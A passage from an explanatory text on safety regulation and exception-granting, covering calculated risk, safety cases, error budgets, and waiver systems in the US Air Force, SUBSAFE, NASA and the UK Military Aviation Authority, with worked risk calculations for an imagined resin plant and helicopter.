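If engineers cannot observe a rare accident, they can try to calculate its probability and compare it with a limit. Suppose that cooling fails at the resin plant once in ten years, and that the alarm and the automatic system for stopping the reaction then each fail one time in 100. Multiplying the three figures gives one explosion in 100,000 years. If the limit is one in 10,000 years, the plant is well within it.

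The multiplication is valid only if the alarm and the automatic system fail independently. Suppose both draw power from one supply, which is dead one time in 500 when the cooling fails. Once the engineers learn this, their estimate becomes roughly one explosion in 5,000 years, which is about twenty times worse and over the limit, even though the plant itself has not changed.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that such calculations give a false sense of control, especially when an organisation accepts a manufacturer's figure for how rarely a part fails. These figures usually assume proper maintenance, which companies tend to undervalue. The method itself can also be wrong, as with the explosion analysis that would have predicted no deaths in the Texas City trailer. Calculated risk is probably better for comparing designs than for declaring one of them safe. At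 the resin plant, the useful finding is that the two barriers need separate power supplies.

### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide it into four parts. For the resin reactors, these might be:

- *Scope.* The case covers two reactors, a list of approved recipes and a minimum number of trained operators.
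- *Objective.* Each reactor should explode less than once in 10,000 years.
- *Argument.* Overheating can start in only five ways, and at least two independent barriers stop each of them.
- *Evidence.* This includes laboratory tests of the recipes, alarm test results, wiring diagrams and training records.

The operator writes the safety case, someone else reviews it, and a regulator or board then decides whether the activity may go ahead. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the operator proves otherwise. The operator must explain why the completed tests justify the conclusion, not just list them. If the operator wants to run a new recipe at the plant, the old case does not cover it.

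Safety cases are a form of loose-tight control, although regulators seldom call them that. The operator may use any method it can defend, but must defend it before starting. Safety cases spread through energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics complained that detailed design rules did not make companies think about their whole system. Buhl and colleagues propose them for advanced AI, where a developer would also have to justify the capability thresholds in its own safety policy.

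Critics reply that good safety cases are so hard to write and review that many safety cases give false assurance. The writer also wants to conclude that the system is safe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. That opinion deserves only moderate weight, because practitioners rarely see the accidents that would prove them wrong.

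A safety case also cannot make up for missing evidence. In their illustrative sketch for an AI system, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the rule of three, it would take 30 million years without such an event to show from the record alone that a system was below that line. The safety case therefore has to rest on its argument and on tests of the individual steps. Its advantage over a bare assurance of safety is that a reviewer can see which steps lack evidence.

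### Error budgets in software

Software companies can control some outcomes directly because their services fail often. Google's error budget is a clear example of loose-tight control, though Google does not call it that. The company fixes how much failure it will accept and what happens when a team exceeds that limit, and otherwise leaves the team to decide what to release.

1. The business sets an availability target. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* treats this as a question about the product, which depends on what users will be happy with and what alternatives they have. Suppose the target is 99.9 per cent.
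2. The remaining 0.1 per cent is the error budget. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the service may be down for 43.2 of them.
3. While any budget remains, the team releases new features freely.
4. Each failure uses some of it up. Suppose a bad release on day 3 costs 25 minutes, a network fault on day 12 costs 10, and another bad release on day 20 costs 15. The total is now 50 minutes.
5. Releases stop until the total for the previous 30 days is back within budget. If nothing else fails, that happens around day 33, when the first outage drops out of the count.

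*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) is a version that Google published as a model. It uses a four-week window and can count failed requests rather than minutes, so a service that receives a million requests in that time may have 1,000 errors. If a single incident uses more than a fifth of the budget, the team must investigate it and carry out at least one top-priority fix. Stopping releases makes sense because, by Thurgood's figure, changes cause roughly 70 per cent of outages. However, Google Cloud (2018) describes a freeze on new features as close to a last resort.

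The policy allows fixes for security problems and for the most urgent class of fault to go out during a freeze. If people disagree about the calculation or about what the policy requires, the chief technology officer decides. The policy does not say that anyone can waive the freeze for an important product launch, so a company that wants to allow such waivers would have to name the person who can grant them.

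An error budget suits failures that are frequent and recoverable. The team gets new information every few days, most users who meet an error can try again, and a release freeze removes the main cause. None of this is true of a reactor explosion. If a plant set itself a budget of one explosion in 10,000 years, its managers would see an untouched budget every month until the first explosion used up the whole allowance, and stopping work then would not save the people it had killed. The ethics also differ, because a team may deliberately accept some downtime in order to release faster, but no decent company plans to use an allowance of deaths. Google's *Embracing Risk* notes that in safety-critical systems the tolerance for risk is usually part of the product's definition, whereas Google's engineers work theirs out with the product's owners.

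A hazardous plant could still apply the method to precursors of accidents. It might allow a certain number of small leaks or failed alarm tests each month, and postpone all optional work once it exceeded that number. The count would have to come from instruments or independent inspectors as far as possible, because a team has a strong motive not to report a leak that would cause its work to be postponed.

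### Evidence on performance-based regulation

Regulators face the same measurement problem. Outcome rules are often called "performance-based" regulation, and action rules "prescriptive". The US National Academies compared the two in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), drawing on pipelines and offshore oil. Its committee found the labels confusing. For example, people often call a requirement to run a safety management programme performance-based, although it is a process rule that tells a company how to manage risk and sets no result. The committee did not find either type better in general. The choice depends on the hazard and on what the companies and the regulator are capable of. Because catastrophes are rare, it is very hard to show that any set of rules has prevented them.

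Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and David Lazer argued in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) that outcome rules suit cases where a regulator can measure the result cheaply. If it cannot, it should specify the method when the companies are much alike, and require each company to plan for its own risks when they differ. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), Coglianese concluded that enthusiasm for outcome rules rested largely on theory, with little research on how they perform.

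There is better evidence on process rules, but it concerns everyday pollution. Lori Bennear (2007) studied 14 American state laws that made factories review their use of toxic chemicals and plan reductions. Using data on about 31,000 plants, she found that those under such laws did more to cut pollution at its source. Factories report their releases every year, which gave her an outcome to measure, but nobody has comparable data on explosions.

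Even a measurable outcome can be misleading if companies know how it is tested. Coglianese and Jennifer Nash describe in *The Law of the Test* (2017) how truck engine makers in the 1990s, and later Volkswagen, sold diesel engines with software that kept emissions low during tests but let them rise on the road.

New Zealand's leaky buildings are the best-known failure of an outcome-based code. In the early 1990s the country replaced detailed building rules with a code that stated required results, such as walls that kept out moisture and structural parts that lasted at least 50 years. Builders put up many houses with new kinds of cladding that let water in and trapped it, often over untreated timber frames. The frames rotted inside the walls, where the owners could not see them. In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that about 42,000 homes were affected and the cost would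 be around NZ$11 billion.

Defenders of outcome rules reply that the code's aims were sound but the checking failed. Private certifiers competed with local councils to approve buildings, which gave them a reason to be lenient. An approved technical standard had allowed the untreated timber, so a specified method was partly to blame. The political scientist Peter May, who studied the case in 2003, also put most of the blame on weak accountability. Defenders can add that prescriptive rules have failed too, and that those failures led to safety cases.

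The reply is largely fair, but an inspector who signs off a new house cannot observe whether its frame will last 50 years. Even an honest inspector must base the approval on something visible that day, such as the type of timber or a drained gap behind the cladding. Better accountability would have helped, but the inspectors would still have needed some rules about materials and building methods.

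### Fixing some of the means

Where nobody can measure an outcome in time to prevent harm, the organisation must prescribe some of the means of achieving it. It should choose means that someone can check now and whose failure would otherwise stay hidden until an accident.

At Texas City, for example, managers knew before the start-up that the tower's level gauge, a sight glass and a pressure valve were faulty, but the start-up went ahead without repairs. Enforcing a rule against starting the unit with a faulty level gauge would not require accident statistics, and a supervisor could check compliance in minutes. The American refining industry later adopted this kind of rule for trailers. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a new standard bans lightweight wooden trailers from hazardous areas, so a local team no longer has to judge whether one would be safe there.

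When rules fix the means, people may complete the procedure and forget its purpose, as Webb saw at Texas City. In *Learning from failures in complex systems*, Denyer and Pilbeam gathered the views of 30 British safety experts, who found specific rules easier to put into practice than broad principles, but Denyer and Pilbeam warn that relying too heavily on rules encourages box-ticking. The warning is based on expert opinion, not a measured effect, but it matches what happened at Texas City, where staff ticked off critical start-up steps they had not completed. A fixed rule should therefore require a working barrier as well as a completed task. For example, "do not run the reactor unless the alarm has passed a test this month" is a stronger rule than "test the alarm every month".

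At the resin plant, the managers have already fixed the setting of the automatic system that stops an overheating reaction. They would now also fix its separate power supply and the test it must pass. They could let operators choose how fast to feed in chemicals, as long as they follow the approved recipe and keep the temperature within its limits, because they can watch the temperature and slow the feed before any harm is done.

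## Deciding who may grant an exception

Sooner or later, someone at the resin plant will want to run a reactor whose alarm has missed its monthly test. The technician may be ill, for example, and a customer may be waiting. The production manager knows the reactor and the crew better than anyone at head office and could decide in five minutes, but also has a delivery target that can only be met by allowing the run.

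### Why a unit approves too much

Suppose a unit would gain £10,000 by departing from a rule, with a 0.1 per cent chance of an accident costing £50 million. The expected cost is 0.001 × £50 million = £50,000, five times the gain, so the organisation should refuse. But if the unit would bear only a tenth of the loss, and other parts of the organisation the rest, the unit's own expected cost is £5,000. That is less than its gain, so the unit would approve the departure.

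More generally, the unit approves a departure whenever the gain *g* exceeds *spL*, where *p* is the chance of an accident, *L* is the loss and *s* is the unit's share of that loss. The organisation should approve only when *g* > *pL*. With the figures above, the unit would wrongly approve any departure that gained it between 5 and 50. It would turn down the departure in the example only if it bore more than a fifth of the loss.

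Everyone in this example is honest and careful, but they won't learn of their mistake from experience. A manager who approves 100 such departures has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no accident. The unit's accounts will then show a gain of 1,000 and no losses, although the organisation should have expected to lose 5,000.

A central safety office is likely to make the opposite mistake. If the chance of an accident were 0.01 per cent, the expected cost would be 5, so the organisation should accept the departure for a gain of 10. But the safety office receives none of the gain and some of the blame if anything goes wrong, so refusing always looks better to it.

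One remedy is to pass the decision up to someone responsible for both the gain and the whole loss. A plant director responsible for every unit would compare the gain of 10 with the loss of 50 and refuse. The same problem arises at company level, because a company compensates its neighbours for only part of the harm an explosion does them. This is one reason to leave control of some rules to a regulator.

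### Four tiers in the US Air Force

US Air Force regulations mark most of the requirements they place on units with a code that shows how senior a person must be to waive the requirement. The Department of the Air Force's *Publishing Processes and Procedures* (2023), amended in July 2025 and corrected in May 2026, defines four tiers, which also apply to the Space Force.

| Tier | When rule-writers use it | Who may grant a waiver |
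|---|---|---|
| T-0 | The requirement comes from outside the department, for example from a law or a Defense Department directive | Only the outside authority |
| T-1 | Non-compliance creates a strong risk of death, injury, mission failure, legal jeopardy or fraud | The head of a major command, or a director there, in coordination with the official who approved the rule |
| T-2 | Non-compliance may create a moderate risk of injury, mission failure or similar harm | The head of a major command, or a delegate no lower than the first general above the unit |
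| T-3 | The risk of such harm is relatively remote | The wing commander, or a delegate no lower than a squadron commander |

A major command is one of the service's largest divisions, such as the one that runs its airlift. A wing is one or two levels below that and typically runs a single base.

A commander may request a waiver if complying would create an unacceptable risk, if the drawbacks of complying would outweigh the benefits, or if the unit lacks the resources to comply. The commander must explain in the request why a waiver would not bring about the harm that determined the rule's tier. Lack of resources is a generous ground, but a commander who uses it must work on the shortage while the waiver lasts, put the approved risk controls in place and keep reassessing the risk.

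These are waivers in the strict sense, with an end date. One in the lower three tiers lasts for the period requested or until 90 days after the approving commander's tour ends, whichever comes first. The predecessor's waivers therefore lapse within those 90 days unless the new commander renews them, because the manual regards a waiver as "the expression of a specific commander accepting risk". The manual sets no other maximum, so a commander with two years left could approve a waiver lasting two years and three months.

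The rule owner's role depends on the tier. For T-1, the official who approved the rule takes part in the decision and makes the final decision if the two sides cannot agree. If a T-1 request concerns one individual rather than a unit, however, the manual only recommends consulting that official. For T-2 and T-3, the commander decides alone, and the office responsible for the rule receives a copy within 30 days.

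Commanders can also grant waivers retroactively where no law or higher authority forbids it. The manual allows this only when someone understood and accepted the risk but had no time to complete the form, and commanders may not use it to excuse failings that inspectors have found. The commander's own account may be the only evidence of which of the two happened.

The system works only if each rule is given the right tier, and rule-writers have reason to pick a high one because nobody will criticise them for making a rule hard to waive. The manual tells them to use the lowest acceptable tier, but it gives T-1 to a requirement that offices replace bullet points with numbered paragraphs when they update old regulations, and breaking that requirement seems unlikely to kill anyone. If waivers of trivial rules need a major command's approval, its staff have less time to examine waivers that could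 kill someone.

T-0 requirements set the outer limit on the exceptions the department can grant. The Department of the Air Force's *Risk Management* (2026) adds that the department has no power to waive statutory requirements on risk, however good the risk assessment.

### Graver risks, more senior signatures

The tiers attach a level of authority to a rule, whereas American weapons programmes attach one to a hazard. Their standard is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually known as MIL-STD-882E, and its current edition is an amendment, the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). The standard covers the risk left after engineers have done what they can to a design, so a programme may need a signature even if it has broken no rule.

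Under the 2012 text, engineers first rate how bad an accident could be. "Catastrophic" covers anything that could kill someone or cost at least $10 million, and "negligible" means no lost working day and a cost below $100,000. They then rate how likely it is, from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. A grid combines the two ratings into a risk level of high, serious, medium or low.

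The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020) names who must accept each level before anyone is exposed to the hazard. The program manager can accept a medium or low risk. A serious one needs a program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and a high one needs the acquisition executive for the whole service. (The Air Force renamed its program executive officers "portfolio acquisition executives" on 4 July 2026. AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026), guidance for its acquisition staff, treats the two titles as synonymous, so the signature for serious risks has presumably moved with the job.)

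For a hazard that could kill a mechanic, the risk is high if engineers expect the accident to happen at some time in the life of an aircraft, serious if they think it unlikely but possible, and medium if they call it improbable. The program manager can accept a medium risk alone. The engineer responsible for the rating works for that manager, who avoids going to a superior if the estimate drops by a step or two. Even an honest team could easily be wrong by a step, since one overlooked power supply at the resin plant changed the estimated risk of an explosion by a factor of twenty.

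The Department of Defense partly guards against this by involving the people who will use the equipment. A "user representative", speaking for its operators and maintainers, must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. The representative must be of equivalent rank to the person accepting the risk, so that a colonel does not have to oppose a general. In a briefing on the policy, the U.S. Air Force (2015) explained that users can veto a risk they find unacceptable. Medium risks do not require their agreement, however, so a team that rates a deadly hazard too low avoids both the senior signature and the users' veto.

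### SUBSAFE and the loss of the *Thresher*

A senior official who also answers for cost and delivery still has a conflict of interest when deciding whether to grant an exception. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, addresses this by having different people judge safety.

The Navy set up SUBSAFE in 1963, within months of losing the submarine *Thresher* and all 129 people aboard on a deep test dive. A Navy court of inquiry thought a pipe joint in the engine room had probably failed. Before the dive, the shipyard had tested 145 of the boat's brazed joints and found about 14 per cent below standard, but had not tested most of the others.

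SUBSAFE covers only the parts that keep seawater out of the hull and those that let a flooding submarine recover. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) describes how it divides authority among three parties. The program manager is responsible for a submarine's cost, schedule and quality. A technical authority, made up of engineers whom the program manager does not control, sets the specifications and decides which designs and repairs are acceptable. A separate safety and quality office checks the evidence that the work meets those specifications. The program manager can choose only among the options the technical authority accepts, even if another would be cheaper.

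The evidence must be a record of an observation, measurement or test that someone else can verify. A welder's word that a joint is sound does not count, even if the welder is right.

A shipyard that cannot meet a specification must report a "departure from specification" and get it approved. Major departures go to the technical authority at Naval Sea Systems Command, the Navy's headquarters for building and maintaining ships, while authorised engineers nearer the work can approve minor ones. Temporary departures, which last until a planned repair, are waivers in the sense used here, and permanent ones work like exemptions. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which examined SUBSAFE in 2003 as a possible model for NASA, reported that program managers needed approval from both the technical authority and the office that verifies compliance to adjust a requirement.

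Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since 1963 it has lost only the *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard and had not received SUBSAFE certification. No certified submarine has been lost, although in 2005 the *San Francisco* hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the boat surfaced and returned to port.

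It is harder to say how much of this is due to SUBSAFE. Many of the 16 were early boats with primitive equipment. Between the end of the Second World War and SUBSAFE's creation, the Navy lost three submarines outside combat: one after a battery explosion and fire, one in a collision, and the *Thresher*. Only the *Thresher* is a clear example of the kind of failure SUBSAFE is meant to prevent. At a rate of one such loss in 18 years, three or four would be expected in the 63 years since, and the chance of seeing none would be roughly 3 per cent. That is decent evidence that something improved, though the rate is based on a single loss. The Navy also changed its designs, inspections and emergency procedures after 1963, and the record does not show how much of the improvement came from those changes and how much from taking decisions about departures away from the program manager.

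### NASA's technical authority

The board that studied SUBSAFE was investigating the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam had struck its wing during launch. The shuttle programme controlled its own technical requirements and could waive them, and it was also responsible for the budget and launch dates. It had thousands of waivers in force.

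The board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body that could waive them. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly, so that the programme could not reclassify a worrying event as normal, and would verify for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

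NASA's first version, in 2005, stayed close to this. The agency's chief engineer held the authority and delegated it to "warrant holders", named senior engineers who were each responsible for a system or a technical discipline. In 2006 NASA began moving the authority into its field centres, where most of its engineers work. Its later rules divide the authority into engineering, safety and health branches. Each branch runs from headquarters through the centres to people assigned to each project, who report outside the project's chain of command.

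The change brought the authority closer to people who knew the hardware, but probably made it less independent. A centre's director wants the projects based there to succeed, and the board had asked for an authority with no stake in their success. NASA also gave up the idea of a single body that grants every waiver. Under its project-management rules, the technical authorities must agree, on technical merits, to a decision that leaves a safety risk. If the risk is to human life, the safety organisation must also find it acceptable, the people who will face it (or their representatives) must consent, and the manager must formally accept it.

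The arrangement faced a public test at NASA in June 2006, when the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against launching the shuttle *Discovery* because foam might still come off part of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch. He argued that the danger was to the shuttle and not to its crew, who could shelter on the space station if they found damage. Scolese and O'Connor kept their objections on the record but did not appeal.

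*Discovery* came home safely, but one safe flight is little evidence about a risk of that size. After *Columbia*, the programme could no longer settle the question itself. The disagreement went to Griffin, who was responsible for both the schedule and the astronauts' safety, and he had to overrule his own experts openly.

### What each side knows

The arguments for local authority are knowledge and speed. The crew can see the particular tank or aircraft, which the person who wrote the rule usually cannot. A wing commander can decide a T-3 request the same day, while the Air Force manual gives 30 days as the normal time for answering a formal request. If approval for an afternoon's job takes a month, some people will do the job without asking.

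American defence officials are now making this case. Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, described a shift from "a culture of compliance to one of calculated risk-taking" (Army Times, *Pentagon wants calculated risk culture in weapons buying revamp*, 2025). An Air Force spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that portfolio acquisition executives answered for results but did not directly control functions essential to achieving them, including airworthiness. William Bailey, who oversees Air Force acquisition, called for authority and accountability to be held together "at the point of execution" (Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, *Air Force delivers on acquisition transformation, redesignates executives as PAEs*).

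The complaint is reasonable for staffing and contracts. A manager who answers for a late aircraft ought to be able to hire the people to finish it. Airworthiness is different because it is a judgement about whether the aircraft is safe to fly. If one executive controlled both that judgement and the delivery date, the Air Force would recreate the conflict that the *Columbia* board wanted NASA to remove. An executive who faced the full consequences of a crash might still judge well, but few would face them, because a crash may happen under a successor, long after a late delivery would have been noticed.

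Besides being independent, a central authority can see how exceptions combine. At the resin plant, the cooling fails about once in ten years, and the alarm and the automatic system for stopping the reaction each fail one time in 100. Suppose the production manager agrees to run for a month without a working alarm. The automatic system is still in place, so the chance of an explosion that month is about 1 in 12,000. Suppose the maintenance manager separately agrees to disconnect the automatic system for the same month, relying on the alarm. That manager also calculates 1 in 12,000, but with both barriers out, the chance is actually 1 in 120.

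Each manager calculated correctly but lacked one fact. A shared list of current exceptions would have supplied it, whereas more care or better character would not have. The list has to be up to date before the decision, so the Air Force's 30-day deadline for copying in the rule owner is too slow for short exceptions. A three-week waiver could begin and end before the rule owner heard of it.

Central offices lack some relevant knowledge too. They may not know that the alarm in question has a local spare, or that stopping the reactor halfway through a batch is more dangerous than finishing. They can also lose touch with how people do the work and defend a rule that made sense for equipment the plant scrapped years ago.

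### Requiring two signatures

The rule owner and the risk owner each lack something the other has, so an organisation can require both to sign before anyone departs from the rule. Neither can then overrule the other.

Requiring approval from both the rule owner and the risk owner works best if they answer different questions. If both asked whether the exception was a good idea, the more cautious one would decide every case, and the organisation would again have a safety office that refuses everything. The rule owner should judge whether the proposed departure is technically acceptable, given the rule's purpose and every other exception in force. The risk owner should judge whether the remaining risk is worth taking for this job, and then answer for the result. Similarly, in SUBSAFE, engineers define the acceptable options and a manager chooses among them.

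For the untested alarm, the rule owner might be the plant's process-safety engineer and the risk owner the plant director. The production manager makes the request but signs neither part because, as the incentive example shows, the unit that gains from an exception should not be the one to accept its risk. The engineer sees from the list that the automatic system is off for maintenance until Thursday, and agrees to sign only from Thursday onwards, with conditions. The director then decides whether the order is worth a week of running on one barrier. If the engineer and the director cannot agree, the reactor stays off while someone above both decides and records the reasons, as Griffin had to.

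The risk owner must be senior enough to answer for the whole loss, a sound idea that underlies the Air Force tiers and MIL-STD-882E. The rule owner's pay and promotion must not depend on the project, or the rule owner will approve whatever the risk owner has signed. People in danger who are neither the risk owner nor the rule owner also need a say, and both NASA and the Department of Defense ask for their agreement to the gravest risks. A rule owner who can refuse without consequences also needs some pressure against refusing too readily, such as a deadline and a duty to give reasons.

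A second signature helps only if the second person does some independent thinking. Suppose each signatory would miss one dangerous request in five. If they judge separately, both will miss only one in 25. If the director signs whatever the engineer has signed, they will miss one in five again, and perhaps more, since the engineer may check less carefully, believing that the director is checking. Requiring two signatures also means refusing more sound requests, even when both people do the job properly. If each wrongly refuses one sound request in ten, judging separately, together they will refuse 19 per cent of them.

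Requiring the rule owner to approve each exception is too burdensome for minor rules. The Air Force's T-3 label is one possible alternative. When a rule owner labels a rule T-3, they agree in advance that a wing commander may waive it, so only the commander has to sign each waiver. The rule owner still makes a judgement, but about a class of cases rather than a single request, and can tell from the copies of waivers they receive whether that judgement was sound.

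## Deciding a request for an exception

Britain's Military Aviation Authority, which regulates flying by the armed forces and their contractors, publishes its procedure for deciding requests for exceptions, including the application form.

The authority exists because of an accident on 2 September 2006, when a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in flight and all 14 people aboard died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the government and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot-air pipe. The danger came from the aircraft's design, and a safety case finished the year before the fire should have exposed it. The people who prepared and checked that safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for over 30 years.

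Haddon-Cave called for a regulator independent of the people who buy and fly the aircraft, and for named individuals to answer for the risks. The Ministry of Defence set up the regulator in 2010. It also made certain commanders "duty holders", who are personally and legally accountable for the risk to life from the aircraft under their command. The duty holders are risk owners in the sense used here, and the regulator is the rule owner.

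### Mandatory results and preferred methods

The Military Aviation Authority's *MAA01* explains how its rules work, and *MAA03* how to apply to depart from them. The current versions, Issue 11 and Issue 14 respectively, date from 2024. The Authority's *Notice of authorised amendments (NAA) 2026 documents* (2026) lists no newer issue of either up to late August 2026, but *MAA/RN/2026/03* (2026), a programme of work from the Authority, includes a review of both by March 2027.

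Each regulation begins by explaining what activity it covers, what could go wrong and what protection it should give. Grote's group found that very few of the rules they studied did this. The regulation then states the requirement, marked "shall", which everyone must meet unless they have a waiver or exemption. A preferred method follows, marked "should" to show that another method may be acceptable.

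Under the Military Aviation Authority's old rule on aircraft design, *RA1230 Issue 6*, the official responsible for an aircraft type "shall" ensure that its design meets acceptable safety targets. The rule used "should" for the numerical target, which was that technical faults destroy an aircraft or kill someone no more than once in a million flying hours. So the numerical target was open to negotiation, but the vaguer duty to meet acceptable targets was fixed. This is loose-tight control, although the authority doesn't use the term.

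The arrangement was sensible, because the number suited some aircraft badly. The Military Aviation Authority's *MAA/RI/2024/06* (2024) records that people were unsure whether the number covered losing the aircraft, a death or both. A life raft could also help a design meet the target by preventing a death, without making the aircraft more reliable. Under the replacement, the Authority's *RA1230 Issue 7*, the official in charge of a new aircraft programme sets a target for each kind of failure that could destroy the aircraft or kill someone.

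"Should" is still much stronger than "may". An operator who prefers another method must get the authority's approval first and prove that the method satisfies the regulation. HSE's code on confined spaces, by contrast, requires no approval in advance.

### The three routes

The authority uses almost the same terms as here, but its full name for the first route is "alternative acceptable means of compliance".

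| Route | When an operator uses it | Added risk to life | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative means of compliance | Another method meets the rule's intent better | None | Until its conditions change |
| Waiver | The operator cannot comply yet but intends to | Allowed if the risk owner accepts it | Until a stated date |
| Exemption | The operator does not expect to comply | Allowed if the risk owner accepts it | For the rest of the aircraft's life or of the non-compliance, while its conditions hold |

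A method that achieves the rule's purpose does not count as an alternative means of compliance if it puts people at more risk than the preferred method. The operator must then ask for a waiver or an exemption, and a named person must accept the extra risk. This prevents operators from presenting a riskier method as just a difference in technique.

The standard of proof differs too. An operator proposing an alternative means must show that safety is at least equivalent, while for a waiver or exemption *MAA03* requires evidence of a level of safety acceptable to the duty holder. The regulator can still refuse, but it mainly tests the evidence and reasoning, and leaves the duty holder, who is accountable for the risk, to decide how much risk the flying is worth.

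An operator who fits none of the three routes can ask the Secretary of State for Defence to agree to another course of action. (A separate provision lets people depart from the rules when safety or operations demand it and make their case afterwards.)

### An application from start to finish

Suppose a squadron's helicopter carries casualties from a remote base, usually with four people aboard. Under an invented rule, the operator should scan a fitting in the rotor head for cracks every 500 flying hours. The squadron's only scanner is away for repair and will not be back until four months after the next scan is due. The helicopter flies 50 hours a month, so the squadron wants to fly up to 200 hours past the limit.

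On the Military Aviation Authority's *MAA Air Safety AWE Application Form*, the applicant first quotes the rule word for word, then proposes a substitute. The squadron might offer to examine the fitting with a small camera every 40 hours. A camera misses cracks that a scanner would find, so the risk rises and the squadron needs a waiver with an end date.

The safety assessment comes next and is the main part of the application. It must contain a justification, a detailed assessment of the risk, the measures that will reduce it and references to the supporting evidence. Applicants may cite past experience, but only to support those measures. They therefore can't rely on the argument that the helicopter has always been safe, which is roughly what people believed about the Nimrod before its accident.

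The applicant must also list related exceptions, including expired and rejected ones. Current exceptions matter because they can combine, as the two disconnected barriers did at the resin plant. If the squadron already had a waiver for a broken vibration monitor, it could not rely on that monitor to warn of a crack. The regulator can also see from a past rejection that somebody has already found a problem with the idea.

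The applicant must then explain how everyone affected will hear about the waiver, and why that method will reach them all. For the helicopter, those affected include the pilots, the mechanics on every shift and any other unit that borrows the aircraft. A notice in the squadron's office would not reach a crew from another unit.

Next, the manager responsible for keeping the aircraft airworthy signs to endorse the application and identifies who will hold the risk. Each risk holder then signs a declaration that the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The form has room for five declarations.

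A grid in the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1210* determines how senior the risk holder must be. In the September 2025 version, replaced in June 2026, an accident that kills three or more defence staff is "catastrophic", and one that is unlikely to happen in ten years is "improbable". An accident that is both is a medium risk, which belongs to an "operating" duty holder, the middle of three levels. Low risks stay with the "delivery" duty holder below, and very high risks go to the "senior" duty holder at the top.

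The grid is deliberately crude. It has only four steps each way, because Haddon-Cave recommended a simple one and the Military Aviation Authority wanted people to think rather than calculate. As a result, a risk can triple without changing its rating. The helicopter flies 600 hours a year, so if its chance of a fatal failure rose from 1 to 3 in a million per hour, the chance over ten years would rise from 0.6 to 1.8 per cent, and both are rated "improbable". The authority warns that a risk's place on the grid does not show whether the risk is tolerable or ALARP, so people can use the grid to identify who should decide a request but not to make the decision.

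The authority aims to answer within 30 working days, or six weeks, of receiving everything it needs. If something is missing, it stops counting the days, and after two months it may cancel the application. Applying does not count as compliance, so the squadron should apply at least six weeks before the scan is due or expect to ground the helicopter. Six weeks is slow for a unit whose scanner has just broken, so the procedure works much better for problems that people can foresee.

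More senior officials decide requests that are complex, new or contentious. A refusal must include reasons. The authority grants approval in a letter that states any conditions, such as extra monitoring, and sends copies to the people who need them for audits. It may later ask for evidence that the squadron is meeting the conditions.

A waiver is invalid after its end date. If the squadron sees that the scanner will be late, it should ask for an extension at least 30 working days before that date, which is about the eleventh week of a four-month waiver. The person who approved the safety assessment, or a successor, must state that it is still valid and that they still accept the risk. If they cannot, or if the squadron misses the end date, the squadron has to make a new application. Unlike a US Air Force waiver, a British one can stay valid after the duty holder who accepted the risk leaves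 the post, but the successor should review the existing risks on taking over.

### Working out the added risk

Suppose engineers estimate that the overdue scan raises the chance of a fatal technical failure from 1 to 3 in a million per flying hour. The increase is 2 in a million, and over 200 hours that comes to

200 × 0.000002 = 0.0004,

or 4 in 10,000. The same 200 hours would have carried a risk of 2 in 10,000 even with the scan done on time, so the total is 6 in 10,000.

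An extra risk of 4 in 10,000 is easier to grasp as flying time. At the normal rate, a crew would have to fly 400 more hours to run the same extra risk, which is eight months of this helicopter's work. The duty holder is in effect deciding whether the waiver is worth that much additional exposure. The helicopter would also be flying at three times the rate set by the old design target of one in a million for the whole aircraft. This comparison does not settle the matter, because the target applied to an aircraft's design and the authority has since dropped it, but it does show that the increase is not trivial.

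The calculation also depends heavily on the estimate of 3 in a million. If the true figure were 30, the added risk would be 58 in 10,000, or about 1 in 170. The regulator should ask how the estimate was made. An accident-free record would be almost no help, because by the rule of three, 20,000 flying hours without a fatal failure rule out only rates above 150 in a million. Results from earlier scans would be better evidence, since they show how often cracks appear and how far they have grown. But even if the squadron had scanned 60 fittings of this age and found no cracks, up to 5 per cent of such fittings could still be cracked.

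### Approving, adding conditions or refusing

Before asking whether the risk is worth taking, the regulator and the duty holder need to know whether the squadron can avoid it. Suppose another base would lend its scanner for £5,000. British government economists value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, so with four people aboard, removing a risk of 4 in 10,000 is worth 0.0004 × £8 million = £3,200. The loan costs about one and a half times that, which is hardly a gross excess, so the risk is not ALARP while the squadron leaves the scanner unborrowed. The right answer is to refuse. (The sum also leaves out the price of the helicopter, which would strengthen the case for borrowing.)

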